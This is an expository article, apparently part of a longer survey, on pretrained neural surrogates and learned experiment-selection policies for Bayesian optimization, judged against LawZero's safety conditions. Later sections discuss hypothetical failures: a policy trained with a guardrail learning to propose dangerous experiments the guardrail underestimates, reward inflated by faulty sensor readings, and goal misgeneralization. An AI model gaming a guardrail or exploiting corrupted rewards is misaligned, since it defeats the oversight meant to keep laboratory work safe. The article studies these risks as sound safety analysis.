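PFNs belong to the family of neural processes, which Marta Garnelo and colleagues introduced in 2018. The first neural processes averaged all the visible results into one summary before making a prediction. A PFN is a transformer, so it can compare each candidate with every individual result. Its prediction for a candidate doesn't depend on the other candidates or on the order of the results. Other groups had already tried transformers as surrogates on toy functions, including Nguyen and Grover, whose version output a normal distribution instead of bins. Maraval and colleagues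 found in 2022 that a PFN could match or beat a Gaussian process and run about ten times faster, but needed many new results before its predictions adapted. Müller and colleagues report that the slow adaptation disappeared with longer training.

### Choosing the prior

Müller and colleagues built three main priors. The simplest is a Gaussian process with fixed settings, which they used to check the network against exact answers.

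The second imitates HEBO, a Gaussian-process optimizer that won a NeurIPS competition in black-box optimization. For each synthetic function, the program first draws random values for the noise, the overall scale and the lengthscale of each input, which is roughly how far the input has to change before the outcome becomes hard to predict from earlier results. The PFN therefore learns to average over these settings instead of fitting a single best value. An extended version, HEBO+, also makes 30% of the inputs irrelevant, because real tuning problems often include settings that do nothing and a standard Gaussian process cannot easily express the probability that an input is irrelevant.

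The third prior generates each function by randomly drawing a neural network's architecture and then its weights. The PFN has to predict the resulting network's output.

Users can also say where they think the best setting lies. They choose an interval I and a confidence ρ between 0 and 1, and the prior becomes a mixture:

p(D | ρ, I) = ρ · p(D | maximum in I) + (1 − ρ) · p(D)

Suppose the original prior gives a 25% chance that the maximum lies in the top quarter of the range, and a chemist is 60% confident that it does. The chance rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.70. The network takes the interval I and the confidence ρ as extra inputs, so one trained network can handle many different hunches. A hunch changes the surrogate's predictions but not the acquisition rule.

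### The 2023 experiments

Müller and colleagues first tested whether the approximation made searches worse by comparing it with a Gaussian process that used the same HEBO-style prior and had its settings refitted to the data. For each number of inputs, they drew 1,000 functions from that prior and ran each method for 50 evaluations.

| Inputs | Gaussian process found the better result | PFN found the better result | Ties |
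|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 206 | 239 | 555 |
| 2 | 144 | 154 | 702 |
| 10 | 169 | 171 | 660 |

The PFN performed competitively, but these functions were drawn from the prior it was trained on. To test how well that prior suits real problems, the researchers used 105 tasks in which an optimizer tunes the settings of a machine learning model. Each search again had 50 evaluations.

- HPO-B supplied 51 tasks with recorded results, mostly for tree-based models. The HEBO+ network beat all the baselines, including HEBO itself, and the network with the neural-network prior performed about as well as the best of them.
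- Bayesmark supplied 36 tasks where the optimizer could choose any setting. With a standard set of starting points, the HEBO+ network did about as well as HEBO or slightly worse, and the other network lost to HEBO.
- PD1 supplied 18 tasks on large neural networks. The HEBO+ network beat HEBO, and the other network clearly lost to it.

So the choice of prior mattered at least as much as the decision to use a PFN.

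Two of the most impressive results should be read with some caution. On Bayesmark, the PFN clearly beat every other method when it started from a single point in a corner of the search space. This surprised the researchers, because that point is a poor start, but they had tried three starting designs on the same benchmark, so luck may have played a part. On PD1, adding a user prior improved results much further, but the researchers based that prior on where the optima lay in all 18 tasks. The improvement therefore shows how much a prior can help when the user already has a good idea of where the optimum lies. Three of the paper's four authors list an affiliation with Prior Labs, a company that develops PFNs commercially.

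Speed is a more consistent advantage. *Fast and Accurate Bayesian Optimization with Pre-trained Transformers for Constrained Engineering Problems* (Yu, Picard and Ahmed, 2024) uses the released PFN on fifteen test problems where a design also has to satisfy limits, such as on cost or stress. The acquisition rule multiplies EI by the probability that the design meets each limit. A Gaussian process needs a separate model for every limit, whereas the PFN handles all of them in one forward pass. The PFN ran about ten times faster and was also better at finding good designs that met the limits.

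The released network accepted at most 18 inputs, and by 2023 PFNs had only been shown to work well with up to about 1,000 results. They also do worse on data that are improbable under the prior. In *Anisotropic Trust Region Warping for Prior-Data Fitted Networks in Bayesian Optimisation*, Younger, Chugh and De Ath (2026) found that as a function's lengthscale grew beyond the most common value in training, a PFN's predictions became increasingly worse than those of a refitted Gaussian process, and its searches also performed worse.

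### A surrogate that never trained for optimization

The best recent evidence for the design comes from TabPFN v2, a PFN built for ordinary tables of data, not for Bayesian optimization. Its developers trained it on synthetic tables generated from random causal models. In *Zero-Shot Bayesian Optimization with TabPFN* (AutoML 2026), Rogers and Ponnada used it as a surrogate without changing its weights.

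Each search began with at least ten random evaluations. At every step after that, TabPFN predicted the outcomes of 5,000 candidates, and an upper confidence bound rule with a multiplier of 1 on the uncertainty term picked the next one to evaluate. The main test covered 16 search spaces from HPO-B, with 430 matched comparisons and 50 evaluations per search. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 means the search found the best available result.

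| Opponent | TabPFN's average lead | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.046 | 0.033 to 0.060 |
| Tree-structured Parzen estimator | 0.038 | 0.027 to 0.050 |
| Gaussian process, upper confidence bound | 0.033 | 0.022 to 0.044 |
| Müller and colleagues, HEBO+ prior | 0.020 | 0.009 to 0.032 |
| Müller and colleagues, neural-network prior | 0.017 | 0.009 to 0.027 |
| Deep ranking ensembles | 0.008 | −0.002 to 0.020 |
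| Gaussian process, EI | 0.006 | −0.001 to 0.013 |

The Gaussian process was tested with two acquisition rules. With upper confidence bound, it used the benchmark's default multiple of only 0.1, which leaves little room for exploration. With EI, it was statistically level with TabPFN. This suggests that TabPFN matches a competently run Gaussian process without needing any fitting. TabPFN's lead over the older HEBO+ network also missed the strict significance threshold that Rogers and Ponnada had set in advance to allow for multiple tests.

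The paper also claims that TabPFN needs half as many evaluations as deep ranking ensembles, a method that trains separately for each search space, because TabPFN's score after 50 evaluations equals theirs after 100. But going from 50 to 100 evaluations improved the ensembles' score by only about 0.008, so a tiny difference in score can look like a large reduction in evaluations. TabPFN did not have this advantage early in the search, when the ensembles did better with 20 evaluations than TabPFN did with 10.

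On a second benchmark, YAHPO-Gym, TabPFN took a median of 4.4 seconds for a 200-evaluation search on a graphics processor. HEBO took 633 seconds on an ordinary processor, which is how its released software runs. Without a graphics processor, TabPFN is 100 to 190 times slower and loses much of this advantage. Both authors work at Amazon, which rents out graphics processors, but they published their code and raw data so that others can check the results.

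### Whether the acquisition rule matters

If a network predicts well, it may hardly matter which fixed acquisition rule uses its predictions. Rogers and Ponnada tested this by changing the rule while keeping TabPFN as the surrogate. They used equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out any difference larger than a chosen margin. An ordinary significance test can't show that two rules are equally good, because it may miss a real difference when there is too little data.

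On HPO-B, the margin was 0.01. EI and log EI both passed against upper confidence bound at 50, 100 and 200 evaluations. Thompson sampling failed at 50 evaluations, where passing would have required a margin of 0.018. A variant of upper confidence bound failed at 100, where passing would have required 0.012. On YAHPO-Gym, all four alternatives passed with a wider margin of 0.02.

These margins are not small compared with the differences between methods. A margin of 0.01 is more than a fifth of TabPFN's 0.046 lead over random search, and larger than the measured gap between TabPFN and the Gaussian process with EI. The tests show that no rule was much worse than the others on these benchmarks, but not that the choice of rule is irrelevant.

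The rules also chose very different experiments. On average, only 1.5 of the top ten candidates under EI were also in the top ten under upper confidence bound, and at more than half of the steps the two lists did not overlap. This is harmless when tuning software, since the searches ended with similar results, but in a chemistry laboratory two routes to the same result could involve very different hazards.

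Rogers and Ponnada attribute the equivalence to calibration. TabPFN's 95% prediction intervals contained the true outcome about 94% of the time on HPO-B and 95% on YAHPO-Gym. Another pretrained network, TabDPT, was badly overconfident. Its intervals contained the outcome only 35% of the time, and the choice of rule affected its results. After the researchers widened its uncertainty estimates, the rules became equivalent. This is good evidence for their explanation because the correction changed the uncertainty estimates but not the network. But all the tests involved tuning machine learning models, and none included an information-gain rule.

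### Neural surrogates for molecules

Tuning benchmarks provide little evidence about laboratory science, where a candidate may be a protein sequence instead of a short list of numbers. In *Practical Bayesian Optimization for Scientific Discovery*, an ICML workshop submission, Chaudhry, Murphy and colleagues (2026) compared methods on 61 tasks involving proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules. Each task came from an established set of experimental measurements. Large pretrained models converted every candidate into a list of numbers, and a surrogate learned to predict the measurement from that list.

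Gaussian processes consistently lost to neural surrogates combined with Thompson sampling. Two kinds of surrogate did particularly well:

- An ensemble trains several small networks on the same results. They disagree most where there is little data, which gives an estimate of uncertainty. For Thompson sampling, the program can pick one network at random and run that network's favorite candidate.
- A variational Bayesian last layer is a single network that treats only its final layer of weights as uncertain. This keeps the calculations close to those of a Gaussian process.

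In both, as with a PFN, the network only predicts and a fixed procedure chooses. But these networks train on the results of the current search, whereas a PFN needs no training during the search. A PFN would also struggle to reproduce this approach exactly because, as Müller and colleagues note, it predicts each point separately and can't draw one consistent function across many points, which standard Thompson sampling requires.

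The abstract reports which methods performed best but not by how much, so it can't be used to estimate how many experiments a laboratory would save. James Harrison and Jasper Snoek co-wrote the study and also helped develop one of the winning surrogates. *Bayesian Optimization via Continual Variational Last Layer Training* (Brunzema, Jordahn and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that surrogate, found a more qualified advantage. The surrogate beat Gaussian processes on problems with complicated relationships between inputs but only matched well-tuned ones on established benchmarks.

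Tuning is a recurring problem in these comparisons. *What Actually Matters for Materials Discovery* found that Gaussian processes with default initial settings did hardly any better than random selection, so beating a badly configured Gaussian process is weak evidence for a neural surrogate. In the TabPFN study, the acquisition rule alone accounts for a 0.027 difference between the two Gaussian process results.

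### Testing the design against LawZero's conditions

A laboratory therefore loses little performance by using the network only for prediction. The design also does well on most of the conditions in the LawZero safety argument, although some were written for a much more general system.

Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that only the posterior minimizes. The PFN loss satisfies this for any data the prior can generate, once the constant entropy term is subtracted. But it doesn't constrain the network's output on data the prior can't generate, and barely constrains it on data that almost never appears in training. In those cases, the output depends on incidental details of the network's architecture and training.

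The LawZero Predictor learns the posterior for one fixed dataset, whereas a PFN learns to produce the posterior for any dataset and receives the real results as input after training.

The design's greatest strength is that training doesn't reward the surrogate for the consequences of its predictions, because it involves no laboratory or search. Müller and colleagues say they trained the older PFN surrogate on functions drawn from a prior. Rogers and Ponnada instead describe it as trained on optimization runs, which might have taught it to behave like an optimizer. However, Müller and colleagues did choose some settings of the prior by how well the resulting searches performed, which weakens the claim that consequences played no part.

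It is less clear whether the ensembles in the molecular study follow the rule, because they are retrained on results from experiments that their own predictions helped to select. This doesn't automatically break the rule, since Bengio and colleagues allow later observations into a new training run as ordinary records.

**Symmetry between possible futures.** LawZero's mathematical version of this condition concerns shuffles of future events, including the effects of the system's own answers. A PFN's prior contains no such events, so the condition barely applies. But a simpler symmetry is easy to check. Under a zero-mean Gaussian process prior, a function and its negative are equally probable, so reversing the sign of every result should also reverse the sign of an exact predictor's predictions. A network biased toward high outcomes would fail this test.

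**Contextualized data.** The design meets this condition easily, because the results in a search are direct measurements.

Bengio and colleagues define a stateless predictor as one whose output depends only on the current query, with no writable memory of earlier ones. A PFN keeps no memory between calls. Its weights stay fixed during a search, and the software passes in the full list of results each time. That list carries information from one round to the next, including the results of experiments that earlier predictions helped choose, but it sits outside the network as a table of numbers that people can read and edit.

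**An explicit rule.** EI is an explicit formula, but the rest of the system must be explicit too. Geminiani and Klein freeze the weights of the released PFN surrogate and train a second network to choose experiments from its predictions. The surrogate predicts as well as before, but the complete system no longer meets this condition.

LawZero requires its Predictor to answer questions about what would happen if it released a particular prediction. A PFN has no input that specifies which prediction is released. This omission is usually harmless because the quantity being measured, such as an alloy's strength, doesn't depend on the prediction. It could matter if a technician repeats only the measurements that disagree with the prediction, because the prediction would then influence the recorded result.

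The LawZero guardrail needs probabilities of harmful events, and training has to give enough weight to questions about harm. A surrogate for alloy strength can't estimate the chance of a fire. If the hazard is measurable, the constrained method that Yu and colleagues used is a partial substitute. For example, the rule could multiply EI by the predicted probability that pressure stays below a limit. This covers only the hazards that somebody thought to measure, and a high enough EI can outweigh a substantial risk unless the rule excludes every candidate whose risk is above a strict cutoff.

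LawZero's safety theorem doesn't literally apply to a PFN surrogate, because the theorem concerns predictors that assign probabilities to statements about the world, whereas a PFN predicts the value of a numerical function. Researchers could try to prove a similar theorem for PFNs, but they would first have to define what makes a numerical surrogate dangerous and connect that definition to a guardrail that can recognize the danger.

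The reasoning about training still applies. A small PFN also has the safety advantage of a narrow system. TabPFN, for example, was trained only on synthetic tables, which contain no information about laboratories or people. A large language model can also serve as a surrogate, but its training on human text brings back the problem of imitated human drives. It offered no compensating advantage, at least in the molecular study, where the purpose-built surrogates outperformed it.

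## Learning the selection policy end to end

A neural network can also learn to choose the experiments. Its developers run it through many practice searches, grade each search by its results, and adjust the weights to make the better choices more likely. The network learns a selection policy, a mapping from the results so far to the next experiment. Training is end to end when one network both predicts and chooses, and the developers use the grades to adjust all of its weights.

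People who build these systems object to fixed rules for several reasons, one of which is that somebody has to pick the rule. In *In-Context Multi-Objective Optimization*, Zhang, Hassan and colleagues (2025) point out that performance depends heavily on the rule, the kernel and the starting points when data are scarce, as they usually are in Bayesian optimization. In *PABBO*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) would rather learn a good combination from data than guess one.

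Maraval and colleagues add that a surrogate and a selection rule trained separately may not suit each other. Training the surrogate only for accuracy gives errors of the same size the same penalty, even though an error near the maximum harms the search far more than one in an unpromising region. End-to-end training can also use the results of the search to correct the surrogate's predictions.

Zhang, Hassan and colleagues also object that most rules look only one step ahead. Like Zhang, Huang and colleagues, they train their policies to plan further ahead.

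### What a one-step rule misses

Suppose two more experiments can be run and the best result so far is 0. Experiment S yields 0.6 for certain. Either experiment L yields 1 and experiment R yields 0, or the reverse, with equal probability.

Expected improvement (EI) gives S a score of 0.6 and L and R scores of 0.5 each, so it runs S. L then has a 50% chance of improving the best result by 0.4, for a score of 0.2. EI runs L and finishes with a best result of 1 half the time and 0.6 otherwise, an average of 0.8.

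A two-step planner starts with L. If L yields 1, the search has succeeded. If L yields 0, R must yield 1, so the planner runs R next. Either way, it finishes with 1.0. EI does worse because its score for L doesn't include the value of what L's result would reveal about R.

EI has this problem, but other hand-written rules can avoid it. Upper confidence bound would also start with L or R if it added more than 0.2 standard deviations to the mean. So would a rule that maximizes information about where the best result lies. A program could also check every possible sequence of experiments, but only in a problem as small as this one. Training a policy does that planning in advance, when more computing time is available.

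### The Neural Acquisition Process

Maraval and colleagues present their system, the Neural Acquisition Process (NAP), as the first end-to-end design of its kind. They train it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives numerical rewards. Supervised learning would need examples labeled with the correct score for every candidate experiment, which are not available.

They set up each search as follows:

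- The state consists of all the results so far, the number of the current step and the total budget.
- The action is the next experiment.
- The reward after each step is the best result found so far.

The policy learns to maximize the sum of these rewards, averaged over many training tasks. The true maximum of each task is fixed, so a higher best result always means lower regret. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.98, which slightly favors finding good results early.

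In the example, running S and then L earns 0.6 and then 0.8 on average, or 1.4 in total before discounting. Running L and then R if needed earns 0.5 and then 1.0, or 1.5 in total. The better plan therefore earns more reward. With a discount factor below 0.5 per step, running S first would earn more.

The step number and the budget matter because the best choice depends on how many experiments remain. When only one remains, S is the best choice.

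MetaBO, an earlier system by Michael Volpp and colleagues, also used reinforcement learning, but only to learn the selection rule. It kept a Gaussian process as the surrogate, whose predicted means and variances it passed to a small network. NAP's transformer takes the raw results instead. Like a PFN, it ignores the order of the results and treats each candidate separately, but it outputs both a prediction and a score for each candidate.

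During training, NAP converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to sample an experiment, so that it tries a variety of choices. Two experiments with scores of 0.5 and 0.4 would have a 73% and a 27% chance of being chosen. After training, NAP always chooses the experiment with the highest score.

Reinforcement learning alone trained this network badly. Maraval and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward, which rises only when an experiment sets a new record. An untrained policy chooses at random, so experiment number t has a 1/t chance of being the best of the first t. Over T experiments, the expected number of records is

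1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T ≈ ln T + 0.58

A training search of 24 steps has about 3.8 records on average, and one of 100 steps has only about 5.2. The signal doesn't become richer as the policy improves, because a nearly perfect policy finds the maximum almost immediately and sets no records after that.

To provide more feedback, the researchers added a prediction task. A separate output of the same network predicts hidden results from visible ones, much as a PFN does, and the training objective combines the two tasks:

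total objective = expected search reward + λ × log likelihood of the hidden results

The weight λ is set to 1. The prediction examples come from random splits of recorded datasets rather than from the policy's own searches, because a good policy's searches cluster around the maximum and would give the network little information about the rest of the function.

The training tasks are related problems with recorded results, such as the accuracy of one kind of model on many datasets. If a dataset is small, the researchers fit a Gaussian process to it and sample extra datasets from that process. Training used 120,000 practice searches with about 2.9 million choices in total and took about ten hours on four graphics processors.

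### Comparison with a fixed rule

Maraval and colleagues tested NAP on four kinds of problem:

- **Model tuning.** They used six search spaces from the HPO-B benchmark.
- **Solver tuning.** They adjusted 135 settings of SCIP, a program for optimization problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. They trained on 103 problems and tested on 42.
- **Antibody design.** They searched for 11-letter protein sequences that bind strongly to a target in simulation, with 109 targets for training and 32 for testing.
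- **Chip design.** They searched for sequences of 20 operations that simplify a circuit, with 30 circuits for training and 9 for testing.

NAP achieved the lowest regret on the last three. On HPO-B, it was statistically tied with OptFormer after 100 steps. OptFormer is a transformer that also takes the names and descriptions of the settings as input, and it has about 250 million parameters, compared with about 15 million for NAP.

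The most useful comparison is between NAP and NP-EI, a baseline that trains a PFN-style surrogate on the same tasks and then applies EI. NAP beat NP-EI on all four kinds of problem, which is direct evidence that learning the selection policy can help. The size of the advantage is hard to judge because Maraval and colleagues report regret as curves, without a table of values.

They also compared four versions of the system on another tuning benchmark, with 20 tasks for training and 15 for testing:

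| Version | Trained to predict | Choice of experiment | Search reward changes the predictive layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | Yes | Learned | Yes |
| Pre-NAP | Yes, then frozen | Learned | No |
| NAP-RL | No | Learned | No separate predictive training |
| NP-EI | Yes | EI | No |

The full NAP had the lowest regret. It beat NAP-RL, which shows that the prediction task helps. Its lead over Pre-NAP matters more for safety, because it suggests that some of the benefit comes from letting the search reward change the layers that make predictions. A laboratory could freeze those layers to keep them purely predictive, but it would lose that part of the benefit.

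A weakness of the comparison with NP-EI is that EI was the only fixed rule tested. In the TabPFN experiments, the choice of rule mattered little with a well-calibrated surrogate but more with an overconfident one. If the NP-EI surrogate was poorly calibrated after training on so few tasks, better calibration might have closed some of the gap.

Speed provides no reason to prefer the learned policy. In the solver experiment, each evaluation took two hours, and a whole search took 25 days:

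| Method | Computing time per search, excluding evaluations | Total time, including a share of the training |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process with EI | 585 seconds | 25 days, 10 minutes |
| MetaBO | 30 seconds | 25 days, 12 minutes |
| NP-EI | 2 seconds | 25 days, 36 minutes |
| NAP | 3 seconds | 25 days, 1 hour |

NP-EI is as fast as NAP in practice, because the speed comes from replacing the Gaussian process with a trained network. Neither saves time overall when evaluations are this slow. NAP also needs a new model for every search space.

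### Learning from preferences

PABBO and a later system called TAMO come from an overlapping group of researchers, most of them at Aalto University in Finland. Both add a prediction loss to a policy loss, as NAP does:

L = L_policy + λ L_prediction

Both use λ = 1 and begin with a warm-up phase that trains only prediction.

PABBO handles problems where a person compares two options instead of scoring them. For example, the person might pick the better of two designs, and PABBO would use that choice to select the next pair. Gaussian processes need slow approximations to learn from comparisons, which can leave the person waiting between pairs.

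The network receives only the comparisons, but its reward is the highest hidden value among the options it has shown so far. The training program can calculate this reward because it generated the functions. The prediction task is to guess which option in a new pair would win. The warm-up takes 3,000 of the 8,000 training iterations. Zhang and colleagues found that skipping it made PABBO much worse, whereas changing λ afterwards had only a mild effect.

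They compared PABBO with five strategies based on Gaussian processes and with random choice:

- On synthetic functions, PABBO had the lowest or second-lowest regret. It ran about 12 times faster on average than the fastest Gaussian process strategy.
- On three search spaces from HPO-B, it ranked first on average, closely followed by a Gaussian process method.
- On real preference data, it came second for 85 kinds of candy and third for 100 kinds of sushi.
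- On the six-dimensional Hartmann function, it did worse than most of the Gaussian process methods. The researchers suggest that this function, which has many local peaks, differs too much from the training functions.

PABBO also has an advantage over the Gaussian process models because its training reward uses hidden values. It still performed well on a one-dimensional test function when rankings replaced these values, so the advantage may not explain much of its success.

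None of the baselines in PABBO combines a learned surrogate with a fixed acquisition rule, so the experiments can't show how much of the improvement comes from the learned selection policy and how much from a network that predicts preferences well.

### Planning for several objectives

TAMO, Zhang and colleagues' system for multi-objective optimization, handles problems with several conflicting goals, such as finding an effective drug with few side effects. Usually no single option is best on every goal, so the system searches for the Pareto front, the set of options for which any improvement on one goal makes another worse.

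The reward measures how much of the possible range of outcomes the results cover. Suppose two goals each run from 0 to 1, and the search has found results of (0.8, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8). Each result covers a rectangle with its opposite corner at (0, 0). The rectangles each have an area of 0.32 and overlap by 0.16, so together they cover 0.48. If the best possible set of results covers 0.80, the reward is 0.48/0.80 = 0.60. A new result of (0.7, 0.7) would raise the covered area to 0.57 and the reward to 0.71.

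TAMO trains entirely on functions sampled from Gaussian processes, and a single trained network can handle different numbers of inputs and objectives. Its warm-up takes 393,500 of the 400,000 training iterations, so less than 2% of them use the reward. Removing the prediction task made the results far worse.

On functions like those in its training, TAMO did about as well as the best Gaussian process methods. It beat them on two of three unfamiliar test functions and lost to two of those methods on the third. It did slightly better than its closest rival on an oil sorbent design problem that had been cut from seven adjustable inputs to two. On a laser-plasma problem with more inputs than TAMO had trained on, it trailed the conventional methods.

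TAMO proposed experiments 50 to 1,000 times faster than the methods it was compared with. In the conventional methods, most of the computing time went into finding the point with the highest acquisition score. TAMO avoids this search by scoring a fixed list of 2,048 candidates, but a hand-written rule could also score a fixed list.

The best evidence that planning ahead helps comes from a test in which Zhang and colleagues trained one version of their policy for 100-step searches and another for single steps. The 100-step version did better on all but one of the test problems. The test is close to a comparison with EI, because a policy trained to get the best result after one more experiment should learn to make the same choices. But the one-step version trained on randomly chosen past results, whereas results in a real search cluster in promising areas, so some of its disadvantage may come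 from unfamiliar data instead of a lack of planning.

As with PABBO, no baseline pairs a learned surrogate with a fixed rule. Stopping TAMO's training after the warm-up and applying a standard multi-objective rule to its predictions would provide one, and would show how much the last 6,500 iterations add.

### Testing learned policies against LawZero's conditions

LawZero's safety argument for its Predictor does not cover these systems, mainly because their reward depends on the results of their own choices. Those results occur in simulation or on recorded tasks, but the practice searches stand in for real use, and training reinforces whatever leads to better outcomes in those searches.

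Bengio and colleagues rule out training signals of this kind even if the preferred outcome has nothing to do with the harm they want to prevent. Their rule therefore excludes rewarding a policy for finding strong alloys, although a strong alloy isn't dangerous in itself. They also suggest inferring intention when a system reliably reaches an outcome that undirected behavior would almost never reach. Finding such an outcome takes a signal that shows when the search is getting closer. LawZero withholds that signal from the Predictor, whereas NAP's reward provides it after every step.

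NAP often trains on results recorded before training began. Its choices then only determine which recorded result it receives next, so it can't influence the real world during training. This is safer than learning in a live laboratory, but the policy still learns to select for high outcomes. If somebody reversed the sign of every result, a selection policy would search for the experiments that used to be the worst.

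The training objective also doesn't specify a single correct choice. In the example with S, L and R, starting with L or R is equally good, so the reward doesn't determine which one the policy learns. LawZero's requirement of a single minimum is meant to prevent such ties.

Adding a prediction loss doesn't restore the guarantee. In these systems, the output that makes predictions shares many layers with the output that chooses experiments, so the search reward changes features that the predictions rely on. With unlimited capacity, the prediction output could still match the posterior, but real networks have limited capacity. Developers could check for damage by comparing the accuracy and calibration of the predictions before and after the reward phase.

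TAMO devotes only a small share of its training to the reward, but it still fails LawZero's condition, which concerns the kind of signal and not its amount. The network might meet the condition at the end of TAMO's warm-up, but the final network doesn't. Pre-NAP comes closer to meeting it because the reward never changes its predictive layers, but the part that chooses experiments still fails.

The case for LawZero's theorem relies on training not directly favoring dangerous predictors, whereas a search reward directly favors particular outcomes. This difference removes the main reason to think that training would concentrate on a dangerous policy only by accident, though it doesn't show that such a policy is likely. The theorem also groups predictors by their distance from the posterior, and a selection policy has no equivalent measure.

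Some of the other conditions are easier to meet. The data are mostly numbers from measurements or simulations, so the policies have little human text to imitate. PABBO learns from people's comparisons, but these record what somebody preferred. Like a PFN, the networks keep no memory between calls, but a policy can still use the history the software supplies to carry out a plan over many steps, as when it runs R after L fails.

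The policies do poorly on the requirement for explicit criteria, because scores like NAP's come from millions of learned weights. The reward is explicit, but the policy may not have learned to maximize exactly that. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described this problem as goal misgeneralization, in which a system behaves as intended during training but follows a different goal once in use. For example, if the strongest materials in training all contained a lot of nickel, a policy might learn to select for nickel instead of strength. Its scores would look normal until it reached a problem where nickel made the material weaker.

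### The defense from narrowness

A selection policy that fails these conditions isn't necessarily dangerous. Bengio and colleagues (2025) accept that a system with goals might be safe to operate if its knowledge and actions are narrow enough, but they caution that narrowness doesn't eliminate the risk and that several narrow systems might collude.

Existing selection policies fit this description well. NAP learns from tables of settings and results, and TAMO learns from artificial functions. Neither has any information about its operators, its computer or the laboratory, and both can only pick from a supplied list of candidates. Such a policy has a goal in the 2025 paper's sense, since it favors some outcomes over others, but it has almost no means of pursuing it in unexpected ways.

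So the defense depends on the system being weak, whereas the argument for the Predictor is supposed to hold for a highly capable one. The defense could fail as selection policies become more general. OptFormer already takes text about the problem it is solving as input, and Zhang and colleagues hope to turn TAMO into a "universal engine" for optimization. Handling more kinds of numerical problem wouldn't by itself give TAMO knowledge of the world, but building a similar policy on a large language model would.

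The 2025 paper also recommends limiting an agent by shortening its planning horizon, because a system that can't plan far ahead is less able to carry out a complex and dangerous plan. But the main reason to train a selection policy is to plan further ahead than EI does, and TAMO performed better with 100-step training than with one-step training. A laboratory that shortened the horizon for safety would lose some of that advantage.

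A narrow policy can still cause an ordinary accident. If the list of candidates includes an explosive mixture, the policy could choose it without any information about explosions. People therefore have to control what goes on the list, and equipment limits have to apply whatever the policy chooses.

The defense is also stronger if training stays in simulation, where the policy can increase its reward only by finding better points on the function. Training on live results could reward measurement errors. Suppose a faulty sensor sometimes records a strength of 2.0 for a sample whose true strength is 0.5. The reward counts the best recorded result again after every step, so one false reading early in the search would increase the reward at every later step. Further training could then make the policy favor experiments that trigger the fault.

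The 2025 paper also proposes using a predictor without goals as a guardrail for narrow systems of this kind. This could work even if the policy met none of the LawZero conditions, because the decision to allow each proposed experiment would depend on the predictor.

The guardrail would need knowledge of chemistry and equipment that a surrogate for alloy strength lacks. Bengio and colleagues also require a guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it checks. This requirement should be easy to meet when checking a policy as narrow as NAP, but would become harder to meet for a more general policy.

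Risk can also build up over a search. If the guardrail allows each experiment a 0.1% chance of a serious accident, and accidents are independent, 100 experiments carry about a 10% chance of at least one. The guardrail would need to limit the risk of the whole search as well as that of each step.

Developers should also keep the guardrail out of the policy's training. A policy that gets no reward for blocked experiments would learn to propose experiments that pass, including dangerous ones whose risk the predictor underestimates. Adding the guardrail only after training avoids this problem, as long as developers don't later retrain the policy on searches that used the guardrail.

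## Whether a predictor joined to a fixed rule already pursues a goal

The case for a purely predictive network rests on the assumption that it matters which part of the system a network learns. Another position is that this makes little difference to whether the system pursues a goal, because in both designs a machine takes the results so far, works out which experiment looks best, and runs it. If one trained network pursues a goal by doing this, then a network and a formula that do it together arguably do too.

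### The preference inside expected improvement

The objection has a short mathematical basis. Let b be the best result so far and y the result of the next experiment. Afterwards, the laboratory's best result will be max(y, b). Treat this number as the utility, meaning how much the laboratory values the outcome. Its average under the surrogate's predictions is

E[max(y, b)] = b + E[max(y − b, 0)] = b + EI

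Since b is the same for every candidate, the candidate with the highest expected improvement (EI) also has the highest expected utility. In the earlier example with a best result of 1.0, candidate A has an expected utility of 1.108 and candidate B has 1.153, so the rule selects B.

This matches the usual textbook account of a rational agent, which chooses the action with the highest expected utility given its evidence. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) gives a similar summary of the definition used in decision theory, economics and AI, in which an agent selects a policy to optimize an objective. The loop does this for an objective that covers one experiment.

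The preference comes from the acquisition formula rather than the surrogate. If the laboratory instead gives every improvement a utility of 1 and everything else a utility of 0, averaging that utility over the same surrogate predictions gives the probability of improvement, and the loop runs A. Upper confidence bound can't be derived this way, because no fixed utility function has an expected value equal to the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. But it still favors high results, so the objection that the loop already pursues a goal applies to it too, though less exactly.

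LawZero's test of goal-directedness, whether a system prefers some outcomes over others, supports the same conclusion. A surrogate trained on log likelihood has no such preference, but the surrogate combined with EI does. Bengio and colleagues describe an honest predictor's forecasts as "not choices made to bring about a preferred outcome", but running candidate B because it has the highest expected utility is such a choice.

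### Whether training or use makes an agent

LawZero accepts part of this objection, since it allows that a whole system may be agentic even if its Predictor isn't. In the July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues give the example of a scaffold that queries both a guardrail and an untrusted agentic model, where the agency comes from the untrusted model. A Bayesian optimization loop has only a formula in place of that second model. However, they also write that explicit scaffolding can supply whatever agency a system needs.

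The objection therefore applies to a laboratory that uses LawZero's claims about the Predictor to conclude that its whole automated system has no goal. It doesn't contradict the claims themselves.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned draft about LawZero's earlier work, goes further and argues that the guarantee of non-agency holds only while nobody adds a scaffold, and that keeping scaffolds away is "a governance commitment, not a property of the artifact". No theorem about training can show that nobody will add one. The draft carries little authority, since the forum LessWrong automatically rejected it under a rule against text written by language models. Readers can still judge the argument for themselves, and it is especially relevant to Bayesian optimization, where a surrogate normally supplies predictions to a selection rule.

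The July paper allows scaffolds but requires their selection criteria to be explicit and audited. This is still a governance commitment, because someone has to keep doing the auditing. For example, if a laboratory uses a surrogate to find the least toxic version of a drug, changing one sign in the acquisition rule would make the same loop search for the most toxic version, and the way the surrogate was trained would not prevent this.

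People also disagree more broadly about whether training or use makes a system an agent. The view that a system becomes an agent as soon as people act on its advice seems too broad, because it would make a weather forecast an agent whenever a farmer used it to decide when to harvest.

On the opposite view, only training matters. A capable agent is worrying because it selects its outputs for their effects, so it would choose different outputs if people planned to respond differently. An honest predictor gives the same answer whatever people plan to do with it, at least if the answer doesn't affect the thing it predicts. This view explains well why the surrogate isn't an agent, but it is hard to apply to hand-written programs. LawZero's 2025 paper uses a chess program as its example of a system with a goal, and programmers can write a chess program that searches for winning moves without training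 anything.

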